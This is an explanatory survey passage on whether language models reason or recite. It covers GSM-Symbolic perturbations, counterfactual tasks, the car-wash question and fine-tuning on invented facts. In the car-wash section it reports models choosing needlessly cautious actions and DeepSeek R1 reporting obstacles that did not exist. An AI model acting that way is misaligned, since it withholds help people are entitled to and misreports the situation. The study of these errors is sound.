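Changing the names and numbers lowered most models' scores by a few points, and new numbers lowered them more than new names did. Extra clauses greatly lowered the small models' scores but didn't lower o1-preview's. Irrelevant remarks lowered the score of every model in the table. On the kiwi problem, both o1-mini and the much smaller Llama 3 8B wrongly subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

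Mirzadeh and colleagues then put eight worked solutions of the same question into the prompt, with different numbers and no irrelevant remark, so that a model only had to copy the method. The scores of the stronger models they show barely changed, though some weaker models improved a great deal. Eight examples of other questions with irrelevant remarks did not help either of the two models they describe. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

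### How large a drop is evidence?

If a model has a 90 percent chance of getting each of 100 questions right, its score has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. About a third of such scores will differ from 90 percent by more than that, so a drop of 3 points is very weak evidence of a real decline.

The same formula explains why a model's score varied so much among the 50 tests, which Mirzadeh and colleagues found striking. Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst scores were about 15 points apart. For a model that gets 82 percent of questions right, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 3.8 points, and the reported figure was 3.4. With a standard deviation of 3.4 points, the best and worst of 50 scores should differ by about 15 points through chance alone.

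It might seem that 5,000 variants would make the noise negligible, since the standard error for 5,000 independent questions is only 0.4 points. But variants of one template are not independent. A model that misunderstands "double Friday's number" will fail most versions of the kiwi problem together. If ρ is the correlation between answers to two variants of the same template, then 5,000 answers tell us as much about school problems in general as

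5,000 / (1 + 49ρ)

independent answers would. With ρ = 0.5, that is 196 answers, and the standard error is back above 2 points.

The other weak point is that there are only 100 original problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the score on these as exact in their significance test, which makes Phi-3.5-mini's drop of 5.9 points equal to 12 standard errors. If we include the uncertainty in its original score of 88, the drop is 1.8 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of about 2.

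Desi Ivanova and two colleagues made a similar objection in 2025, and Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper. They accept that their results are not statistically significant under Ivanova's assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They point out that a pupil who has mastered school arithmetic but not secondary-school mathematics would get half marks on a mixed test, but not by tossing a coin for each question. Likewise, they argue, a true reasoner should either solve every renamed version of a problem or fail them all. They show that Gemma 2 9B solves some versions of a problem and fails others, even when only the names change.

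This is a reasonable reply, but it supports a different claim. The original argument was that scores fall when the problems are new, which suggests that the models had seen the old ones. The reply is that a model's answers are inconsistent, which could be true even if its average score never fell. This claim also requires a standard for how consistent a reasoner has to be.

### The retest

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again and used a statistical model designed for related questions. It gives each template its own difficulty, known as a random effect:

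ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bV + uᵢ.

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, and V is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a variant. The term uᵢ is higher the easier template i is for the model, so b measures the difference between originals and variants of the same template. The quantity eᵇ is an odds ratio. A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of 0.5 means that the odds of a correct answer halve, which would reduce a 90 percent chance to 82 percent. Długosz and colleagues refitted the regression 2,000 times to find out how much b depended on the choice of problems. Each time, they drew 100 templates at random with replacement and kept all the questions from a template together.

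Nineteen of the 20 models did worse on the variants, and scores fell by 5 points on average. Eight of the drops were significant when tested individually, but 20 tests will produce about one significant result by chance. After a correction for this, only Phi-2's drop, from 60 to 40 percent, remained significant. In the original study, Mirzadeh and colleagues reported the largest drop for Gemma 7B, from 50 to 25.6 percent, but Długosz and colleagues measured 48 and 47.7 percent. The 25.6 may be a copying error, since the original table gives the same figure for another version of Gemma 7B.

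A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real. Scores fell for 19 of the 20 models, which would be overwhelming evidence if the models were independent. But they all answered the same questions, so a single flaw in the questions could have lowered all the scores. Długosz and colleagues found one such flaw in the variants, which contain larger numbers than the originals. The share of numbers below one particular value differs by 12 percentage points between the two sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues had judged the increase unimportant.

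When Długosz and colleagues added the size of the numbers to their statistical model, four of the eight significant drops stopped being significant. Larger numbers don't necessarily explain all of those four drops. For Phi-3.5-mini, the odds ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.59, so the size of the numbers accounted for about half the effect on a logarithmic scale. For Gemma 2B, it rose only from 0.42 to 0.49, or about a fifth of the effect. In three of the other four models, the size of the numbers explained almost none of the drop.

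Phi-2's drop does seem to come from arithmetic errors. When the prompt asked for a short computer program instead of a worked solution, so that a computer did the sums, Phi-2 got 63 percent of the originals and 67 percent of the variants right. It must have been setting up the variants about as well as the originals. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral lost points on the variants only when the prompt used the standard GSM8K format, and the size of the numbers did not explain the loss. Długosz and colleagues attribute those drops to patterns learned in training.

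Długosz and colleagues retested only the changes to names and numbers, not the added clauses or irrelevant remarks, and they did not test OpenAI's models. The result for irrelevant remarks therefore still stands. Noise cannot explain GPT-4o's fall from 95 to 63 percent, which is about six standard errors even if all 50 variants of a template count as a single question.

### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

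Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) built the test in *Alice in Wonderland* from one short problem. They told a model how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than the number of sisters Alice has, because Alice is his sister too.

They wrote four versions with different small numbers and put each to a model dozens of times. GPT-4 was nearly always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and nearly always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. With 60 trials per version, the standard error is at most 6.5 points, so this was not noise. Averaged over all versions and three styles of prompt, GPT-4o was right 65 percent of the time and Claude 3 Opus 43 percent. Most models were below 20 percent. (The versions also differ in whether the brothers or the sisters come first, so the numbers may not be what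 caused the swings.)

The control problems are the best part of the study. They describe the same kind of family but ask how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, or how many girls there are in total. Most models got nearly all of these right in every version, including models that never solved the original problem. The question about girls is especially informative because it has the same answer as the original and needs the same addition. The models could evidently read the problem, add one, and work out that Alice is a girl, but in the original problem they failed to take the brother's point of view and count Alice among his sisters.

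The errors look like those of a faulty rule. In the versions that models usually failed, the most common answer was the number of sisters given in the text, so a majority vote over many attempts would only have confirmed the mistake. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models have a general deficit in generalisation, citing similar results on problems about friends and colleagues. But those problems also depend on counting in a person who appears in the text only as a point of reference. The evidence is therefore strong for a weakness at that step and weaker for a general deficit. Nezhurina and colleagues do not conclude that the models cannot reason at all, since the larger models' correct answers mostly came with correct reasoning.

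Reasoning models did better, though not uniformly. On a harder problem about counting cousins, o1-preview was right almost every time and o1-mini almost never. On a problem about two overlapping circles of colleagues, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from under 60 percent to over 80 percent when only one number varied. The journal version, *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina, 2026), reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 are clearly better than conventional ones but still fluctuate strongly between equivalent versions of a problem.

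### Newer models

By 2026, small changes of this kind made little difference to the better models on school arithmetic. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) used 4,473 altered versions of the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic, with several kinds of change and up to five levels of severity. The scores below are percentages, weighted towards versions whose text changed more.

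| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 94 | 89 | 72 |
| Paraphrase | 97 | 92 | 87 | 69 |
| Misspellings and other noise | 99 | 94 | 85 | 47 |
| Layout | 99 | 95 | 81 | 73 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 97 | 95 | 68 | 73 |
| Padding with inessential detail | 99 | 93 | 65 | 78 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87 | 74 | 69 | 56 |

The irrelevant sentences barely affected the two strongest models' scores, but GPT-4o mini's score fell by about 20 points. All four models scored lower when the prompt included contradictory instructions, such as an order to disregard part of the problem. That partly tests which instruction a model follows, so it is weaker evidence of whether the model can do the mathematics.

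These results are encouraging, but the test differed from the kiwi test. An automatic judge had to confirm that each added sentence was irrelevant. This should have removed the most confusing sentences, and those that remained may have been less likely to mislead a model than the remark about five small kiwis. Golsefid also kept each problem's original numbers and answer, which have been public since 2021, so memorised answers would still be correct. When an edit changed the correct response by giving the question an impossible premise, three of the four models detected the flaw less than a tenth of the time.

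*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim et al., 2026) tested stronger models on a wider range of subjects. It altered the wording of questions from standard benchmarks, including six multiple-choice ones, without changing the answers. For each type of change, it recorded the largest drop in score that any one change caused on each multiple-choice benchmark, then averaged the six drops. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points from changes to words, such as typos and deleted or merged words, but only 0.4 from paraphrases. GPT-5, run at its lowest reasoning setting, lost 9.3 points from changes to words and 5.7 from paraphrases.

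Those figures overstate the typical effect, because the worst of several noisy scores will usually be below the baseline even if the changes do nothing. Typos alone lowered Claude's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 2 points. A chain of thought made Claude more accurate but not much less sensitive to changes in wording. Three kinds of word change lowered its accuracy by 2.8 points without a chain of thought and by 2.4 points with one.

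Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The variance of Y splits into two parts,

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt.

V_item is large if some questions are consistently harder than others, and V_prompt is large if a model answers the same question correctly in some wordings but not in others. V_prompt was about half the total for most of the open models and over a quarter for the two commercial models.

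A model can perform very well even when wording accounts for half of the variance in its results. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right in every wording and the other ten right in half the wordings. Its accuracy is 95 percent, so the total variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The other ten questions contribute 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, or 53 percent of the total. The share is high because the model gets no question wrong in every wording, even though wording affects only a tenth of the questions. Romanou and colleagues also ran each version only once, so V_prompt includes any random variation between runs, and they describe it as an upper bound.

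The newest model in either study is Claude Opus 4.5, and stronger ones have come out since. The studies therefore support a conclusion only about capable models of 2025. Paraphrases and irrelevant sentences rarely made the better ones fail at school arithmetic, but damaged text still lowered their scores by a few points on other subjects.

### From brittleness to "no reasoning"

The argument that brittle models do not reason needs four premises.

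1. The changes leave the problem's method and difficulty as they were.
2. The model's accuracy falls by more than chance can explain.
3. A model with a procedure for these problems would not fall so far.
4. What is true of these problems is true of reasoning in general.

The first three imply that the model has no procedure for the problems in the test. The fourth is needed to conclude that it doesn't reason.

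New names satisfy the first premise. New numbers satisfy it only if they are no harder to calculate with, and in GSM-Symbolic they were somewhat larger. Added clauses do not, because they create more work. Irrelevant remarks should satisfy it, but some are ambiguously worded. One question gives the prices of ten loaves and ten muffins and asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" some of each. The expected answer is $60, since donating the items doesn't change what they cost. Both o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. This is wrong, but a reader could reasonably assume that a condition in the question is meant to be used. The remark about small kiwis isn't ambiguous in this way. Ambiguity could therefore account for some of the drop, and testing people on the same items would show how much.

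The second premise holds for the irrelevant remarks and for the swings in accuracy on the Alice problem, but not for most of the small drops in accuracy from new names and numbers.

The third premise is the hardest to assess, because a model can have a procedure and still make slips in carrying it out. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations that one version of Gemma 2 9B wrote in its solutions. It got 98.9 percent right on the original problems, 98.3 percent on the variants and 97.1 percent on problems with two added clauses. If a solution takes four equations, slips at those rates would cause a drop of about 2 points between originals and variants, which is a fair part of a typical drop. But arithmetic slips explain little of the model's failure on the problems with two added clauses. It solved 42 percent of them, whereas getting 97.1 percent of equations right would leave 84 percent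 of the problems correct even with six equations per solution.

People make mistakes too, and the premise depends on how many. Mirzadeh and colleagues grant that human performance varies, but believe the variation is extremely small on simple problems when people can write down their working. They give no measurements. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) list several ways models' errors resemble known human biases, including sensitivity to how a question is framed. O1-preview's score of 77 percent would be a good reason to deny that it had a procedure if schoolchildren who understood the arithmetic still scored 95 percent after someone added a remark about small kiwis, but no reason if their scores fell from 95 to 80 percent.

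Without human scores, the pattern of errors is the best evidence of how the models solve these problems. Two very different models subtracted the same five kiwis, which suggests that they share a heuristic of using every number in the problem. This works well on school problems, which seldom include unnecessary numbers. However, a model that relied on this heuristic alone would fail nearly every question with an irrelevant number, and GPT-4o correctly answered 63 percent of the questions with irrelevant remarks. Some other process must often have overridden the heuristic, and finding out what happens in the remaining cases requires examining the network's internal computation.

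The fourth premise does not hold in general. Adding two clauses to problems did not reduce o1-preview's accuracy, but adding an irrelevant remark reduced it by 15 points. The models that could not count Alice among her brother's sisters could count the girls in her family. These results are good evidence that many models of 2024 used heuristics on particular kinds of problem, but they do not show that those models lacked procedures for other kinds.

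## Changing the fact that decides the answer

Another test keeps the wording of a problem familiar but changes a fact that decides the answer. For example, Ana might get marbles from Ben instead of giving them to him. This can expose a model that gives the usual answer to anything that looks familiar. New names, typos and irrelevant remarks cannot, because the usual answer is still correct. Some experimenters state the change explicitly, for instance by telling the model to add in an unusual number base, while others alter a word or two without pointing it out.

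### Familiar tasks under new rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) made "counterfactual" versions of 11 tasks by changing a rule in each that people normally take for granted. The prompt states the new rule, and the general method stays the same, so a model that has learned the method should do about as well as on the original task.

Their simplest example is adding two-digit numbers in base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 62, start with the units: 7 and 2 make nine, so write 0 and carry 1. In the next column 2, 6 and the carried 1 make nine again, so write 0 and carry 1. The answer is 100. A model that added in the usual way would answer 89, which is not even a number in base 9. (About a quarter of two-digit sums come out the same in both bases, as 12 + 34 does, and a tester should leave those out.)

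A model could also fail because it doesn't understand the new rule. Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check, a much easier question that depends on the same rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one, such as 20 after 18. The table shows GPT-4's scores, in percent, on five of the tasks when prompted to think step by step.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule | Comprehension check |
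|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Working out what a program returns | Lists numbered from 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Placing objects by compass direction | Directions turned by 180 degrees | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100 |
| Deciding whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

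The chess score under the new rule is close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. GPT-4 also added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in base 9. This difference fits the effects of familiarity seen with ciphers.

Still, GPT-4 did more than recite. After 16 worked examples, its score rose from 38.6 to 88.4 percent in base 9 and reached 99.9 percent in base 8. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained in base 9, but a model that needs so few examples must already have had most of what the task requires. They also found that models that did better under the usual rules tended to do better under the changed ones, and conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

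Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the changed tasks are harder in themselves. One task asks for a particular note of a well-known tune in an unusual key. Musicians often recall the tune in its usual key and then transpose it, and this extra step may lead to more mistakes even for someone with a perfectly general method. Wu and colleagues expect that people could cope with the new rules given enough time, but they did not test any people.

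### Shuffled alphabets

A dispute over letter puzzles shows how hard it is to tell which part of a changed task makes a model fail. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of these puzzles. Hodel and West, in *Response* (2023), suspected that GPT-3 had met similar puzzles in its training data, so their prompt gave it a reordered alphabet, which began x y l k w b f z t n and ended p d i c s e. In this alphabet n follows t, so b f z t changes to b f z n, and by the same rule p d i c changes to p d i s. A model that fell back on the ordinary alphabet would answer p d i d. With the new alphabet, GPT-3 did much worse than people on nearly all types of puzzle.

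Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared over 250 people with three GPT models on letter-string analogy puzzles. They moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet and averaged 75 percent. The models got worse as the alphabets became less familiar, and GPT-4 averaged 45 percent. Yet GPT-4 was always right when asked which letter came next in a shuffled alphabet. The gap between people and GPT-4 was much smaller on harder puzzles. With one extra complication, such as a reversed string, people scored 36 percent and GPT-4 scored 27 percent.

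Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the shuffled puzzles also test counting, because the solver has to convert each letter to its position in the list, and that language models are poor at counting. They let GPT-4 write and run short programs, which it used to look up the positions. It solved 70 of 120 puzzles, about as well as people did, but did significantly worse without the programs.

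Many of GPT-4's remaining errors were also reasonable. In one puzzle, x k l y w becomes x y l k w, and the intended rule is to sort the letters into the new alphabetical order. Swapping the second and fourth letters has the same effect, but it gives a different answer for the next string. Of GPT-4's 50 errors, 23 followed a valid alternative rule like this, a proportion similar to the 39 percent that Lewis and Mitchell found in people.

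Lewis and Mitchell answered that the puzzles don't require counting. To continue p d i c, a solver needs to know that s comes after c, not that c is the 24th letter. They also objected that the programs turned the strange alphabet back into something familiar, since b f z t becomes 5 6 7 8.

Lewis and Mitchell are right that one can solve the puzzle by looking up neighbours, and GPT-4 could look up one neighbour at a time. But turning an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one is a good general method. Webb and colleagues named an obstacle and showed that the answers improved without it, which is what a defence of a model's competence requires. Their experiment doesn't establish that the obstacle was counting, though, because they told plain GPT-4 to give only the answer, while GPT-4 with programs wrote out a chain of thought. Either the programs or the written reasoning could have improved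 the answers.

Counting also doesn't explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. In a puzzle with a three-by-three grid of digits, the empty cell had always been in the bottom right corner. When it could be anywhere, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81 to 48 percent, while people's did not. GPT-4 had no trouble saying where the empty cell was.

### Reasoning models in 2025

Training models to write a long chain of thought did not immediately solve the problem. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 158 pairs of written problems in Chinese, mostly at primary-school level. The second problem in each pair is the first with one crucial condition subtly changed. Leading models, including OpenAI's o1, tended to give the solution to the original problem, and accuracy often dropped by more than 60 percent. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models, with 7 and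 3 billion parameters, that had been trained with reinforcement learning. When the rules in the prompt contradicted familiar facts, their accuracy fell from 74.8 to 41.2 percent and from 64.2 to 36.0 percent. Results from models this small are weak evidence about the best models of the time, but the first paper's results include o1, which was one of the best.

A counterfactual question in the strict sense requires inferring something hidden before applying the change, whereas adding in base 9 only requires following a new rule, as *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) points out. Suppose Ana paid £23 for three £6 books and delivery. To work out what she would have paid for four books, one must first infer that delivery cost £5, then add it to £24 to get £29. On school maths problems adapted in this way, GPT-4o scored 93.1 percent when it only had to apply a change and 68.6 percent when it also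 had to infer a hidden quantity. A smaller model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 fell from 75.3 to 60.7 percent. These drops are not by themselves evidence of recitation, because the problems also require an extra step.

### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants their car washed should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The original post showed four chat assistants all recommending walking. In Wunderlich's follow-up test, only five of 53 models answered correctly every time. The question states no unusual rule, and its wording resembles many questions about short trips where the right answer is to walk. The model has to notice that this trip is pointless without the car.

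Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, studied how models arrive at the wrong answer, beginning with seven open models whose probabilities they could read directly. They calculated a score for each question,

s = ln(p(walk) / p(drive)),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each word as its answer. The score is positive if the model favours walking. They then varied the distance to the car wash in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance ought to matter.

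If the need for the car governed the decision, distance would be irrelevant. The score for the car wash would be negative at every distance, and a graph of it would be a flat line. Instead, in all seven models the score fell as the distance grew, in much the same way as it did for coffee. The two curves had correlations between 0.80 and 0.97, with the car-wash curve lower. To a first approximation,

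s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ,

where d is the distance and δ is a negative number that averaged between −2.0 and −10.1, depending on the model. The need for the car counts as one consideration in favour of driving, and a short enough distance can outweigh it.

At 10 metres, for example, Qwen3-32B's log-odds of walking over driving were 8.4 for the coffee shop and 4.9 for the car wash. Needing the car cut the odds of walking by a factor of about 33, but the model still favoured walking to the car wash by more than 100 to 1. It first favoured driving at 2 kilometres for the car wash and 5 kilometres for the coffee shop.

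One model, GPT-OSS-120B, did choose to drive to the car wash at every distance. But it only weakly favoured walking even for coffee 10 metres away, with a score of 0.9, so a small shift towards driving was enough to produce the right answer. When the errand was to replace a flat tyre, the shift was even smaller, and the model favoured walking at 10 metres.

The curves are less parallel than the correlations suggest, because perfectly correlated curves can have different slopes. For Qwen3-8B the gap was 8.8 at 10 metres but averaged 4.9 over all distances, so the need for the car weakened the effect of distance somewhat but did not remove it. The more serious limitation is that Li and colleagues forced the models to answer at once, without a chain of thought, so the sweeps measure a model's immediate inclination, which may differ from its answer after reasoning. In a broader set of questions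 with free answers, GPT-OSS-120B got only 32 percent right when something had to be at the destination, one of the lowest scores among 14 models.

### Pairs that differ by one fact

GPT-OSS-120B's success at the car wash shows that a right answer can come from a general inclination. A model that has learned to say "drive" whenever someone mentions a car wash, perhaps from discussion of the viral question, would also get it right. Asking about walking to the same car wash to buy a gift card can expose such a model. The two questions are close to a minimal pair, two problems in which one small edit reverses the correct answer.

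Li and colleagues wrote 100 minimal pairs about everyday decisions. In one of them, replacing "couch" with "lamp" is enough, because a person can carry a lamp. The two versions of a pair never differ in length by more than two words. Each offers a choice between a cautious action, such as driving, and an easy one, such as walking. Let p_A be how often a model chooses the cautious action when a hidden fact requires it, and p_R how often it does so after the edit has removed that fact. Selectivity is the difference,

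S = p_A − p_R,

and balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions,

B = ½(p_A + (1 − p_R)) = (1 + S)/2.

A model that always picks the cautious action has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1. Its selectivity (S) is 0 and its balanced accuracy (B) is 0.5, although it would get a perfect score on a test that used only the versions with the hidden fact. Claude Opus 4.6 also had a perfect score on those versions, but it chose the cautious action in 18.4 percent of the others, so S = 1 − 0.184 = 0.816 and B = 0.908. DeepSeek R1 chose the cautious action in 96.4 percent of the versions with the hidden fact and 12.1 percent of the others, so S = 0.964 − 0.121 = 0.843 and B = 0.921. The paired test ranks R1 second and Claude fourth, whereas a test using only the versions with the hidden fact would rank Claude first and R1 fifth.

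| Model | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 |
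| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

Subtracting balanced accuracy from one-sided accuracy shows when a one-sided test flatters a model:

p_A − B = ½(p_R − (1 − p_A)).

The term p_R is the rate of unnecessary caution, and 1 − p_A is the rate at which the model misses the hidden fact. One-sided accuracy is too high whenever unnecessary caution is the more common error, as it was for all ten models. For GPT-5.4, it is too high by ½(0.306 − 0.084) = 0.111.

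Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters, but the way the pairs were chosen favoured the raters over the models. Five raters judged each version of 141 candidate pairs, and Li and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the right action for each version. This rule guarantees the raters a selectivity of at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on the remaining pairs. For DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the 95 percent confidence interval includes the raters' 0.867. The strongest models may well be as selective as people on these questions, while GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout are clearly behind the raters. It would be fairer to compare the models with people who had no part in choosing the pairs.

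Some models still had the original weakness. On the 16 pairs in which something has to be at the destination, as the car does at the car wash, GPT-5.4 chose the cautious action only 47 percent of the time when it was needed. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always chose it. For the other kinds of hidden fact, such as a shop that doesn't offer the service, the ten models averaged between 92 and 100 percent.

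Pairs are also useful for testing remedies. Li and colleagues tried three extra instructions on four models: to think step by step, to list the conditions for success, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations reliably raised selectivity, and only by 0.04. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most obvious resource was unavailable, cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, because R1 often reported obstacles that did not exist. Testing only the cases with the hidden fact present would have missed this drop, since R1's accuracy on them barely changed.

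Automatic grading can also hide correct answers. When Li and colleagues gave a grading model a description of the hidden fact and used it to mark answers to the versions without that fact, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. A grader given only the question, the correct answer and the reply made no such mistakes.

### Noticing a problem and carrying on

A model can recognise the decisive fact and still give a wrong answer. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that cannot succeed, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon or refuelling an electric car at a petrol station. Each request included numbers that could prompt a calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the impossibility and declined to produce a plan 54.8 percent of the time. GLM-5.1 did so in only 27.1 percent of cases, but in another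 44.0 percent it recognised the problem and went along with the request anyway.

Models that had gone along with a request could often supply the relevant facts when the researchers asked about them without the misleading task. In these cases, the models had the knowledge but failed to act on it. The researchers selected requests that a strong model had already failed, so the percentages don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. The test also doesn't penalise unnecessary objections, so a model that objected to every strange request would get a perfect score.

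### Does the question mislead?

One might object that the car-wash question tests conversational assumptions rather than reasoning. People seldom ask whether to walk or drive when only one would work. A cooperative listener might therefore assume that both would, and that the speaker is only going to ask about prices or book a wash. On that reading, "walk" is a sensible answer.

The distance sweeps cannot rule this out, because distance would also matter if a model took the trip to be an ordinary errand, just as it does for coffee. Models' explanations are better evidence. Wu, Xue and colleagues reproduce two replies. One calls such a short drive inefficient, and the other gives difficulty walking as the only reason to drive. Neither mentions booking a wash or leaving the car at home. A written explanation may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but these replies seem to overlook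 the need to get the car there.

The objection applies less to Li and colleagues' pairs than to the viral question, because the team excluded scenarios in which people found both actions acceptable. That filter may have removed the best-known example, the car-wash scenario. One of the 15 candidates that failed validation even after a rewrite has the same label as the car-wash scenario in their earlier, broader set. That candidate could have failed for other reasons, such as an unnatural second version, so its failure is not evidence that people would walk.

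The objection also applies to only one of the two kinds of error. It might excuse a model for suggesting that someone walk to have their car washed, but not for insisting on the cautious action when nothing requires it, which was the more common error in all ten models. It doesn't apply to base-9 addition either, because the prompt states the rule and the model doesn't have to assume anything.

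## Teaching a model new facts and testing what it infers

A model can sometimes answer a question about the real world through an unintended shortcut. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could recall the year and then the host, or it could answer "the United States" because its training text often mentions Johansson and that country together.

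Experimenters can rule this out by inventing the facts. If a composer called Uriah Hawthorne exists only in a fine-tuning dataset, the experimenters know everything the model has read about him. The test has four steps.

1. Invent some facts and work out what follows from them.
2. Fine-tune a model on the facts, usually in many wordings, but leave out the consequences.
3. Ask for the facts themselves in new wordings. If the model can't recall them, its failure to draw conclusions from them means nothing.
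4. Ask for the consequences, and compare the results with a baseline, such as how often the model gives the same answer when the question is about someone else.

*Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) uses "out-of-context reasoning" for cases where a model reaches a conclusion that takes real reasoning, but the reasoning appears in neither the prompt nor what the model has written. In tests, the model usually has to answer without a chain of thought, which would let it write down a stored fact and then reason from the text.

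### The reversal curse

The best-known result of this kind is a model's failure to infer the reverse of facts it had learned. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", each in 30 wordings. The model gave the right name 96.7 percent of the time when asked questions such as "Who is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'?", but gave the right description only 0.1 percent of the time when asked about the name. For other facts, where the training text put the name first, it scored 50.0 percent in the trained direction and zero in reverse.

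A model can score zero despite partial learning, so Berglund and colleagues also compared probabilities. Given a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the dataset. Larger models did no better, and neither did models also trained on a separate group of facts presented in both orders.

This is less surprising given that models learn to predict what comes next. The sentence about Hawthorne teaches the model to produce his name after the title, but not the title after his name. One remedy is to train the model in the missing direction too. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on ordinary text and on the same text with its word order reversed but its names intact, which greatly improved their answers to reversed questions. But *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno,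 Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied related remedies and found little sign that the models had stored a single fact they could use in both directions. Measurements of the models' internals were consistent with two separate entries, one for each direction.

It is less clear how much the reversal curse affects facts learned in ordinary training. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time. Berglund and colleagues call this evidence tentative because they did not know GPT-4's training data. The second test also used only parents whom GPT-4 had already named, which biases the comparison in favour of naming parents.

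A reversal test also requires that the reversed statement follow from the original, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. "Hawthorne is a composer" gives no reason to answer "Hawthorne" when someone asks for a composer. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by writing descriptions meant to fit only one person.

### Joining two facts

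Suppose a model learns from separate documents that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Asking where Russ's spouse was born tests whether the model can combine the two facts. This is a two-hop question, and Hay is the "bridge" between the facts.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 chains of two linked facts. For 450 of them, the training data included the two-hop question and its answer, to teach the models how to handle such questions. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts. All four models, among them GPT-4o, learned the facts and did well on the unseen two-hop questions when they could write out the intermediate step. Without a chain of thought, they scored no better than chance. The two models whose probabilities were available assigned the right city about the same probability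 as a random city.

Llama 3 8B did better than chance in three other arrangements:

- when both facts were in the same training document;
- when both facts were in the prompt, mixed with facts from ten other chains, and there was no fine-tuning;
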